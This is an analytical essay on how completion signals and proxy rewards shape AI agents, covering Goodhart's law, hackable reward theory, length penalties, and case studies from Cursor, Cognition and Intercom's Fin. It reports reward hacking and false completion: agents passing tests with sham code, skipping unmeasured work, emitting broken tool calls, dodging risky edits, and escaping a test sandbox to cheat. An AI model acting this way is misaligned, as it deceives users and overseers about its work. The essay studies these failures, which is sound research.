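A single check of the final result might also cover many interactions at once, without anyone listing them. Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers only one quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. This doesn't follow from their own model, in which the agent already maximises a single sum. If that sum gave every quality its true weight, the agent would divide its effort perfectly. Building such a score is difficult in practice, but may be easier for some tasks than others.

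The paper goes on to claim that reward hacking gets worse without limit as tools are added. Its proof assumes that less complete evaluation always does more harm, but whether it does depends on how the reward changes. Take the square-root example again, with λ at 0.5, equal true values, and an evaluation that covers just one quality:

| Number of qualities | Loss if the reward stays at 1 | Loss if the reward stays at half the total true value |
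|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 71% |

The one covered quality draws most of the effort if its reward grows with the total, but a fixed reward can draw only a limited amount away from the 99 others. The last column is probably closer to practice, since passing the tests usually earns the full reward however many other qualities the task has. So the claim may well be true of many agents, but it depends on the assumption that the reward grows with the total.

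### Does software have a cost of effort?

Since language models apparently don't get tired, one could object that the multitask model doesn't apply to them.

But extra work can lower an agent's score, or use up a resource it needs for the measured part, even if the agent doesn't feel the effort. If neither happens, the objection is right. Checking then takes nothing away from writing, and reinforcement learning on the section count shouldn't discourage or encourage it.

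The best-documented penalty on effort is a length penalty, which developers subtract from the training reward when an agent uses more text or steps. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for its coding agent, based on a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a run. The penalty rises steeply at first and then more slowly because, Cursor says, on easy tasks "every additional bit of effort is felt more acutely".

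This curve has the opposite shape to the one in the 1991 model, where each further hour of work is a greater burden than the last. The agent still has an incentive to drop unmeasured work, because that work adds to the penalty and earns nothing. But the incentive should be strongest on short tasks, where one extra check adds the most to the penalty.

Other developers penalise long runs only when they succeed. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent that earns the full reward of 1 for a solution within a token allowance, and progressively less for a longer one. A solution that reaches the limit on context, turns or time earns 0.5.

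As a rough example, suppose an agent passes the tests 90% of the time, and an extra check would reduce the reward for passing from 1 to 0.95. The check increases the expected reward only if it raises the pass rate by more than about 4.7 percentage points. A check for faults that the tests can't detect doesn't raise the pass rate, so training will discourage it however little it reduces the reward.

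Agents do respond to such penalties. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained small models to carry out requests by writing Python code over several turns, with budgets for tokens, tool calls or steps. Models penalised for overspending were much better at succeeding within budget than models rewarded for success alone. Both groups saw their remaining budget at every turn, so the difference came from the reward. One of the penalties, which the paper traces to the Kimi K3 model, gives −1 to any run that goes over budget, successful or not. A failed run within budget gets 0, so an agent scores higher by stopping with the wrong answer than by finding the right one too late.

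Shorter work can be just as good. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a method that shortened models' reasoning by 56.3% while accuracy rose by 4.3%, so much of the reasoning was apparently unnecessary. Cursor found that its model learned under the penalty to make several tool calls at once, which saves turns without skipping anything.

Other penalties did reduce useful work. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a continuous length penalty cut the median number of turns from 10 to 7 for an agent that judges computer programs, and the agent's "hack success" fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. (In programming contests, a hack is an input that makes a faulty program fail.) *Beyond Token Length* (2025) warns that penalising tokens can lead a model to drop its reasoning entirely late in training, which is close to what the multitask model predicts if the reward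 covers only the final answer. But none of these papers tracked a quality that the reward left out, so they show that penalties change how much work agents do, but provide less evidence about which work they drop first.

### Limits on context and time

A limit can have the same effect as a penalty, because an agent that uses its last tokens for checking has none left for writing. The clearest example is agents finishing early as they near the context limit. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed its context was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. Cognition fixed this by giving the model a million-token window but capping its use at 200,000. The model behaved normally even though it could use no more text than before, so its behavior depended on the limit it expected.

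Not every model has this problem. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't wrap up early when Anthropic ran it in the same software. Cognition doesn't say whether the work Sonnet 4.5 skipped was unmeasured.

Evidence on time limits is thinner. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models under time pressure can stop reasoning and answer incorrectly. *BazaarBench* (2026) tested agents that bought and sold goods in simulated markets. When the researchers added deal targets and deadlines to the instructions, the agents committed to 1,921 deals instead of 1,457. The share of completed transactions linked to a seller failure rose from 14% to 19%. These failures usually happened because the seller had promised the same item to someone else.

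The agents closed more deals and broke more promises, much as one would expect from an agent paid per deal. But the targets and deadlines were introduced together, so either could have caused this, and the share of failures didn't rise in one of the three markets. Promising the same item twice is also different from skipping effort.

### Who pays for the tokens?

The deployer pays for the tokens an agent uses. Unless developers include this cost in the training reward, it affects the agent only through people's decisions about how much effort to allow.

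Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two such decisions from spring 2026. In March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, to reduce delays and help users stay within their usage limits. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. Anthropic also told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final responses. Weeks of internal testing found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one. Anthropic could easily see the savings from the start, but its first tests didn't measure what was lost.

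Paying for checking separately can also be expensive. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured work to one person and the rest to another, so that rewards for the first kind can't draw effort from the second. Anthropic similarly used separate agents to plan, build and evaluate an application. In one comparison, building a video game this way cost over 20 times as much as using a single agent, but the game responded to the controls, unlike the single agent's. Not all of the extra money went on checking, since the game was also more ambitious. But a company that earns a flat fee per finished task would have to pay the difference itself.

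Agents don't seem to economize by default. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models at each step of a task how much more of the budget they would need. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated in all four test environments. The models could also declare a task impossible, but on tasks that eventually failed, they still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish, even after using 60% of the budget. This counts against the idea that agents carefully weigh how much of the budget each check will use. A training penalty doesn't require them to, though, because it favours the habits of shorter runs whether or not the model can estimate how much it will use.

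## Goodhart's law applied to completion signals

An agent can raise its completion count by skipping long tasks or the unmeasured parts of a task, and Goodhart's law covers both cases.

The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who claimed in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. As Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, the social scientist Donald Campbell had already noticed the problem independently. Campbell was concerned that the more heavily people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

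### Four kinds of failure

Goodhart's law alone doesn't explain why a measure fails, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise, so it affects every inexact measure to some degree. Suppose a company tries out many agents on the same tickets and keeps the one with the highest completion count. The count is the number of tickets an agent solved plus some error. If the error varies between agents as much as real ability does, and both follow a bell curve, then an agent that scores 10 above average will typically have solved only 5 more tickets than average. The top scorer is still the company's best choice, but it solves fewer tickets than its count indicates. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes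 this kind of failure as seemingly the easiest to beat, since the company can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount the score.

*Extremal* failure happens when the measure reaches values far outside the range where anyone has checked it. Among customer-service agents that resolve between 40% and 70% of conversations, a higher rate may well mean that more customers got help. But some customers want things that no agent can give, such as a refund the company doesn't allow, and a 99% resolution rate must include some of their conversations. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate because the measure works well throughout the ordinary range.

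*Causal* failure comes from the company's own intervention. Suppose a company notices that agents that tick off items on a to-do list finish more of their work, so it orders every agent to keep a list. If careful planning caused both the ticks and the finished work, the order will produce more ticks without more finished work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from training. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a model that learns simply to write longer answers won't make them more informative.

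*Adversarial* failure requires another party with different goals. In the standard story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An assistant agent that earns a point per closed ticket is in a similar position if it can mark a ticket closed without solving anything.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable case in which a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the data, which nobody had written down as a requirement. The test data was predictable, so the program regenerated each value instead of looking it up.

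Only adversarial Goodhart failures require an agent that optimises against the measure. Regressional and extremal failures require only that someone selects on the measure, and causal failures require only that someone intervenes on it. A completion count can therefore mislead a company even if its agent is honest.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between false acceptance and reward hacking less clear. A model might close a ticket by mistake, get the reward, and become more likely to do it again, without having a goal that conflicts with the company's. Krentsel and colleagues call bad behaviour reward hacking if optimisation favoured it *because* it improved the score. If the tests happen to miss a timing bug in a program, that is a false acceptance, but it is reward hacking if an agent introduced the same bug by removing a safety lock to make the program faster.

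In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described adversarial effects as unlikely in its experiments because the models weren't powerful enough for such strategies. That is no longer a safe assumption. Krentsel and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into live systems in an attempt to cheat.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage a bad measure does depends on how often it differs from the goal by a very large amount. If such large gaps are rare enough, pushing the measure too far is merely useless. If they are more common (a "long tail", in statistical terms), it can be harmful. The gap between a completion count and the goal probably has a longer tail when an agent can close a whole queue with one command than when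 each closure takes a separate step.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of a proxy that can go wrong. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's chance of taking each action in each situation, and its value under a reward is the total it earns on average. Two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, policies π and π′ exist such that

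J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*.

Suppose an agent has 100 tickets and can follow one of two policies. The true objective gives 1 point for each ticket solved and subtracts 1 for each ticket closed but not solved, because the customer has to start again.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
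| Solved | 60 | 50 |
| Falsely closed | 5 | 40 |
| Left open | 35 | 10 |
| Completion count | 65 | 90 |
| True value | 55 | 10 |

B scores higher on the count, 90 to 65, but A scores higher on true value, 55 to 10, so the two rewards are hackable.

A would still be better, by 60 to 50, even if false closures carried no penalty. B would be better only if a false closure were worth more than about 0.29 of a real solution. Repairing the count by removing false closures as they are discovered is also hard, because the company would have to catch more than 71% of them before the count ranked A first.

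Not every simplification is hackable. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and that earns 1 point per room, which makes its reward a completion count. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the count is a safe proxy, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it is worth more than the other two together, but the count ranks it below them. So equal weights are safe when the tasks are close enough in value that none outweighs several others, at least if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

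### Why most proxies are hackable

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction. The set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) is one example. On such a set, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order. In the abstract, Skalse and colleagues write that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which leaves out pairs with identical rankings.

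A policy's value is linear in its *visit counts*, the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each situation. (The formal version gives later actions less weight.) The value is the sum of each visit count times its reward. For example, with s solved tickets and f false closures, the completion count is s + f and the true value is s − f.

If the agent gives up one solution and makes two more false closures, the count rises by 1 and the true value falls by 3. Both formulas are linear, so these changes are the same wherever the agent starts, as long as it has a solution to give up and a ticket left to close. A stochastic policy can also make the change arbitrarily small, for instance by making this trade on one day in a thousand.

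The same argument works for almost any two linear rewards. Each one increases fastest in a fixed direction, and if the two directions differ, some change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. The argument fails only if the directions are the same, so both rewards rank behaviours identically, or if one reward is constant and has no direction.

A company could in principle make the average reward for a false closure match its true value. Suppose each closure earns the agent 1 point, and a false closure has a true value of −1. The company audits a random tenth of all closures, and if an audit catches a false closure, the agent loses that point and 19 more. A false closure then earns 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 on average. The company would need accurate audits and would need to know how much harm a false closure does.

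But this example also shows how strict the definition is. If the fine were 10 instead of 19, a false closure would earn −0.1 on average, and the pair would be hackable again. A policy with 51 solutions and 5 false closures would score higher than one with 50 solutions and none, although its true value is lower. Yet the agent would still gain nothing on average from a false closure, so a hackable proxy can still be reasonable to train on.

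### What changes when the agent has fewer policies

Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that a well-trained agent won't follow bad ones. The set of policies that come close to the best possible score still contains an open set, so the theorem still applies. The set of nearly deterministic policies, which almost always choose the same action in a given situation, also contains an open set.

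For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. With only A and B, they always do. Any proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or hackable.

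Suppose we add a policy C that leaves every ticket open, and the proxy gives 1 point for a solution and −1.25 for a false closure. A then scores 53.75, while B and C both score 0. The true values of A, B and C are 55, 10 and 0. The proxy gives B and C the same score even though B is better, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

This no longer holds if the agent can mix its policies. Suppose it does nothing on 99 days out of 100 and follows A on the other day. Its average score is about 0.54, which beats B's 0, but its true value is only 0.55, compared with 10 for B. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the theorem about stochastic policies seems the better guide to their behavior.

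### Why more training can first help and then harm

A hackable proxy may still be useful for a while. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses visit counts to explain why the true value often rises at first and falls later.

They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible points fill a shape with flat sides, and training moves the agent through it in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the true objective's, the proxy and the true objective both rise at first. Eventually the agent reaches a side and can raise the proxy further only by moving along it, which may lead away from the true objective.

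Suppose the agent has 70 hours for its 100 tickets. Solving a ticket takes an hour, and a false closure takes half an hour because the agent has to write a plausible reply. To make the initial gain visible, suppose also that a false closure now subtracts only half a point.

| Stage of training | Solved | Falsely closed | Completion count | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
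| Hours run out | 50 | 40 | 90 | 30 |
| No tickets left | 40 | 60 | 100 | 10 |

At first the agent has spare time, and because solutions and false closures add equally to the count, training increases both equally and the true value doubles. Once it has no spare time, the agent can close more tickets only by solving fewer, because each solution it gives up leaves time for two false closures. The count still rises, but the true value falls below its starting level.

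The early gain depends on how well the proxy matches the true objective. With the original one-point penalty, the two directions are 90° apart, so the true value would stay at 10 until the hours ran out and then fall to −20.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before the fall. The developer first sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. Training should then stop as soon as

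(gain in the proxy) ÷ (change in visit counts) < sin θ × (the proxy's fastest possible rate of gain).

In the ticket example, the angle is about 79° and its sine is about 0.98. The proxy rises at its fastest possible rate until the hours run out, then at half that rate. The rule therefore stops training at the best point on this path, with 50 solved tickets and a true value of 30.

The rule is cautious because it stops training as soon as *any* true objective within the angle could start to fall. If a false closure were worth 0.8 of a solution, perhaps because the replies usually pointed customers to a helpful page, stopping would give a value of 82, while further training would have reached 88. In experiments reported in the 2023 preprint of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the rule prevented a fall every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on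 the environment.

The rule also requires the developer to know roughly how wrong the proxy is. If the true angle is larger than the assumed θ, the rule may not help at all. The developer could estimate the angle by asking experts to judge a sample of the agent's work, but a developer who can get reliable judgements may prefer to train on them directly.

Karwowski and colleagues generated 30,400 data points from simple simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 situations, with randomly generated rewards. The true value rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of them. This figure is not an estimate for assistant agents, because people don't design completion signals at random.

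### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

The multitask model predicts that effort moves away from unmeasured work. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine the case where an agent can also make unmeasured things worse.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources mean that the agent can't increase all of them forever. The proxy covers only some of the attributes. If the agent keeps improving the proxy until it settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a left-out attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a measured one, and score higher.

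The paper's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system raises the first two at the expense of the last two, all four reach 5, for a total of 20. If it continues until the last two reach zero, the total falls to about 14.

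Nothing in the proxy marks the point where the total was highest. The designers would see revenue and engagement improve the whole way.

The loss can also be unlimited, provided that at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough and that pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually loses more value than it adds. An agent that can only close 100 tickets can do limited damage, but it could do far more if it could also issue refunds or delete customer records. The same completion count therefore becomes riskier as the agent gets more permissions.

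Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to stop the agent from changing anything the proxy leaves out, which removes the problem in theory but is hard to enforce when nobody has a full list of those things. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most. For a support team, that might mean rewarding closures while the queue is long and accuracy afterwards. They prove that this works if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change things faster than people can update its goals. Without the assumption about waste, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the agent off immediately.

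### Does training reach the bad policies?

The theorems about hackable pairs show that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

They also admit that their definition counts disagreements nobody needs to worry about. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but a robot learning to wash dishes won't find that policy. They suggest that later work should weight each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result has a related weakness because it assumes that the agent eventually maximizes the proxy as far as possible, whereas real training stops when the developer runs out of money or is satisfied.

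This is a serious objection. It depends on how training proceeds from a given starting point, so proving that more proxies are hackable can't answer it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study this for training with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. In terms of tickets, let p be the share of tickets that the agent closes and q the share of those closures that are false. The share it really solves is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, which increases the number of real solutions if q stays the same. But q can also change. The score rises while real solutions fall whenever

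p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Policies A and B show the same trade-off. Going from A to B raises p from 65% to 90%, but it also raises q from 8% to 44%. As a result, the agent solves 50 tickets under B, when it would have solved about 83 if q had stayed at 8%.

Moya and colleagues identify two effects on q. First, false completions are rewarded too, so training reinforces them more strongly the more often the agent already produces them. Second, changes that make correct answers more likely may also make false completions more likely, for instance if both require the agent to write a confident report. If those changes favour real work instead, q can fall.

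In Moya and colleagues' simulations, when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell. When 10% were wrong, both the score and correctness improved. The checker was equally flawed in all three cases, so whether the objection holds depends on the starting share of wrong answers.

They also tested a small language model with half a billion parameters. It had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. This shows that ordinary training can reach a very bad policy, but the researchers had made this easy by first training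 the model on a mixture of examples, 30% of which were false completions.

The developer may not be able to tell from the training data that this is happening. Moya and colleagues prove that a record containing only the prompts, the answers and the checker's verdicts would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. A rising completion count is therefore no evidence against false completion, and storing more of the same data doesn't help. Someone has to check some of the work independently. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results in training, the model got 95.2% of its answers right.

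In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems and left known loopholes in the tests. For each of the 325 training runs, they recorded the "onset", the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited a loophole.

The model's initial tendency to cheat did not determine the onset. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it, while others that rarely cheated found the loophole during training and then used it more and more. The same starting model could also behave very differently depending on the learning rate, number of attempts per problem and problem order. Even repeated runs with identical settings had different onsets. Moya and colleagues' simulations varied the starting share and kept the rest of the training the same, so these results don't contradict theirs.

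Whether a model reaches a bad policy depends partly on the developer's choices and partly on chance, so a flawed completion signal can appear safe in one run and fail in the next. Deng and colleagues found that ordering problems from easy to hard made cheating worse, as did allowing more attempts per problem. They simulated different orders in advance and found one that let the model train 96.6% longer before it started cheating, on the same problems and with the loopholes still open. But the researchers added those loopholes deliberately, so we can't use these runs to estimate how often a company's own tests or ticket rules contain one.

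## How products and training come to rely on completion signals

Many companies train and sell agents using signals that can appear even when the work hasn't been done. Unlike Deng and colleagues, they don't leave loopholes in their tests on purpose. Usually someone needed a measure that was quick to collect, or easy to check or put on an invoice, and used it in place of a slower one.

### Two senses of proxy drift

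*Proxy drift* can mean that a measure stays the same while behaviour moves away from the measure's purpose. For example, a support team counts closed tickets for years, and its agents gradually get better at closing tickets without solving the customers' problems. The term can also mean that someone replaces the measure with an easier one. For example, the team used to phone customers after a week to ask whether the problem had gone away, but now it counts a problem as solved if the customer hasn't written back within a day.

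A regular audit can distinguish a change in the agents or tickets from a change in the rule for closing tickets. Suppose the team phones 100 customers with closed tickets each month. If the number whose problem was solved falls from 90 to 70 over a year under the same rule, the agents' behaviour has probably changed, or the tickets have become harder. If the same fall happens in the month when the team changed its rule, the agents may be working as before, in which case retraining them won't help. The number of closed tickets will probably jump that month, so the change can look like progress.

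Changing a measure can also improve it. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot coding assistant for acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. It then saw that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it added a stricter measure, the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. But counting characters favours longer suggestions, and an early version of the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions with too many comments. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused this. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments, and the released model had 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

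### Why fast signals win

Reinforcement learning works best on data from the current version of a model, because each update estimates how that version's choices affect its reward. Jackson and colleagues report in their post on Tab that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Composer, the company's coding agent, can get a new version every five hours. At that pace, a signal that takes a week to arrive would apply to a model 33 versions old.

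There is also a safety reason to update the model quickly. Jackson and colleagues write that training on data from older versions would make Composer more likely to overdo a behaviour that has stopped helping. So, at least with this method, waiting for better evidence about each task may make the update worse.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's approach, in which a code editor plugin records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab to accept a suggestion within 10 seconds. That is reasonable for a one-line suggestion, but 10 seconds isn't enough to find out whether the code works.

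Long tasks add a problem called credit assignment. If an agent takes hundreds of steps and gets a single score at the end, the score doesn't show which steps were good. Cursor describes credit assignment as increasingly difficult in its account of Composer 2.5, whose runs can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. One workaround is to score smaller pieces of work, but an agent can then collect credit for the pieces without finishing anything useful.

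### Why training favours what a program can check

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an industry-wide change in training after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Developers had been training models against a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. For the new reasoning models, they used a verification function, a program that checks whether the answer is right. This is probably a better proxy in mathematics, because people can prefer a well-written wrong answer, but it works only for tasks where someone can write such a program.

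Commercial training services have the same requirement. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* tells customers to start by building a grader that gives each response a numeric score. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Composer, says "the more verifiable your reward is the better". By verifiable, Dzhulgakov means that a machine can produce the reward without a human.

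Barber and Denain give the best public account of how this affects the choice of tasks. For the research group Epoch AI, they gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. Each task in it has a grader, typically automated. For a spreadsheet task, the grader might compare the agent's pivot table with a reference solution.

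People rarely do the grading because there are too many attempts to judge. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each attempt, grading 64 attempts at one task would take almost 11 hours. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000 to build, and its automated grader can then be used on any number of attempts.

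One founder expected rapid growth in office tasks because AI developers "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Examples include filing expense reports and updating customer records, the kind of work people give assistant agents. A grader can easily confirm that an expense report is complete. It's much harder to write a grader that rewards an agent for noticing that the hotel bill looks wrong, so models may get far less practice at that.

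Tasks that a model never solves also drop out of training, because the usual methods compare several attempts at the same task, and the comparison provides nothing to learn from if every attempt fails. Developers can bring these tasks back once the model has improved, and interviewees reported growing demand for longer tasks. But at any given time, training concentrates on tasks that the model can already sometimes finish.

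Interviewees in this business consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one said it takes "many many iterations" to check for reward hacking. For example, a coding model might find the solution online or look up later versions of the code in which a programmer has already fixed the bug. Others complained that many programs pass the same tests although some are much better designed, a problem that preventing cheating won't fix.

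These interviews were anonymous and informal, and some interviewees sell environments, so they have a reason to stress quality. Still, they were describing a weakness of their own products. Barber and Denain add that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year.

### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor gives the most detailed public account of a company turning customers' reactions into rewards. It argues that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer very realistically, but not the programmer. Training on real use removes the error that comes from simulating the programmer.

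Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version of Composer. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues don't list these signals. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, described them to Sequoia Capital only as signs that the user was "happy or sad" about what the model wrote.

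In a controlled comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points, but the gains are modest either way.

Kept edits and dissatisfied messages are also not fully independent evidence, because Daily Dose of Data Science gives them as examples of the rewards. If that is right, the comparison shows that training improved the proxies it was meant to improve. An edit that stays in the code is still a better sign than one the user only accepted, because the user has had more time to find fault with it.

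#### Broken tool calls

Composer sometimes writes a tool call, such as a command to read a file, that is malformed and can't run. Cursor originally threw these examples out of the training data, and the model learned to produce broken calls on tasks it would probably fail.

For example, suppose a good result scores +1, a bad one scores −1, and a broken call gets the example discarded, which is roughly equivalent to scoring 0. A real attempt is better than a broken call on a task the model completes 90% of the time, where it averages +0.8, but worse on a task the model completes 20% of the time, where it averages −0.6.

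The model could have learned this trick without any insight or intention, although Cursor writes that it "figured out" the trick and used it deliberately. Training didn't directly reinforce the broken calls. It made real attempts less likely on tasks where they usually went badly. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 100%, some of the lost probability shifted to outputs that training never penalized, such as the broken calls.

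Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call would now score −1, so even a 20% chance of success would be worth taking.

#### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so when it asked the user a clarifying question instead, there was no edit to penalise. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky, and Cursor reports that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention.

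Asking the user is often the right choice, and Cursor wanted Composer to do it when a request was ambiguous. Tab's reward deliberately gives the model a similar alternative, which is to show no suggestion, and this worked well. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, but its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The suggestions users no longer saw were therefore mostly ones they would have rejected.

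Tab's reward favours holding back only when the chance of acceptance is below 25%, whereas Composer's reward had no such limit, because of what Cursor calls a quirk in the reward function. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the formula.

A company that tracks only the share of edits users keep could easily miss a drop in the number they keep. Suppose a model gets 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 risky. If users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, they keep 70 edits out of 100. If the model instead asks a question in every risky case rather than editing, they keep 54 out of 60. The share kept rises from 70% to 90%, but users get 16 fewer edits that they wanted.

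Both behaviours resemble task neglect, since the model avoided the hard cases and kept doing the easy ones. It didn't claim to have finished anything, so neither was a false completion.

#### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more of a risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, and there is nothing to check the score against. Real users want their work done and will react if it isn't, so each attempted hack effectively alerts developers to a problem.

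Cassano provides some support for this. Models can sometimes tell that they are in a simulated environment, and then try tricks they don't use in production. A model trained on real sessions has no separate test setting to exploit.

But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state, and in both of their examples it didn't. Cursor caught the excess of questions by monitoring the editing rate. Users were certainly reacting to the questions, but the reward didn't turn their reactions into a penalty. Real users can expose a hack only if they notice it and the company records what they do next. A subtle bug that surfaces a month later is unlikely to meet either condition, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

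Live training also exposes users to these problems. Dzhulgakov points out that a bad attempt there spoils someone's work, whereas in a simulation it wastes some computing time. Simulations also let the model try the same task 16 or 128 times, while with a real user it gets only one attempt. For these reasons, Cursor trains Composer in simulation first.

Longer tasks may push Cursor back towards slower signals. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, so users will respond less often but will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Cassano also expects the interval between versions to grow. A return to slower signals would reverse the usual direction of proxy drift, but credit is hard to assign over a long run, which favours faster signals.

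Companies can also use production feedback without turning it directly into a reward. When Cognition heard that a model kept reporting bugs that weren't there, its engineers found that the model lacked an efficient way to look up definitions. They built the missing tools and retrained the model. This process is slower than Cursor's cycle, but engineers have to understand each complaint before they change the model in response.

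### How Fin counts a resolution

Cursor uses its signals mainly for training. For Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, the resolution is also the unit of sale. (The company has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the business in September.)

Under the rules in Sher's help page, much depends on who acts last:

| What happens | Does Intercom charge $0.99? |
|---|---|
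| The customer replies "that helped" | Yes, as a confirmed resolution |
| The customer goes silent after an answer | Yes, as an assumed resolution |
| A human colleague steps in after Fin's answer, before the customer asks for help | Yes |
| The customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect details first, and the customer goes silent | Yes |
| The customer asks for a person and gets one under the default settings | No |
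| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer goes silent | No |

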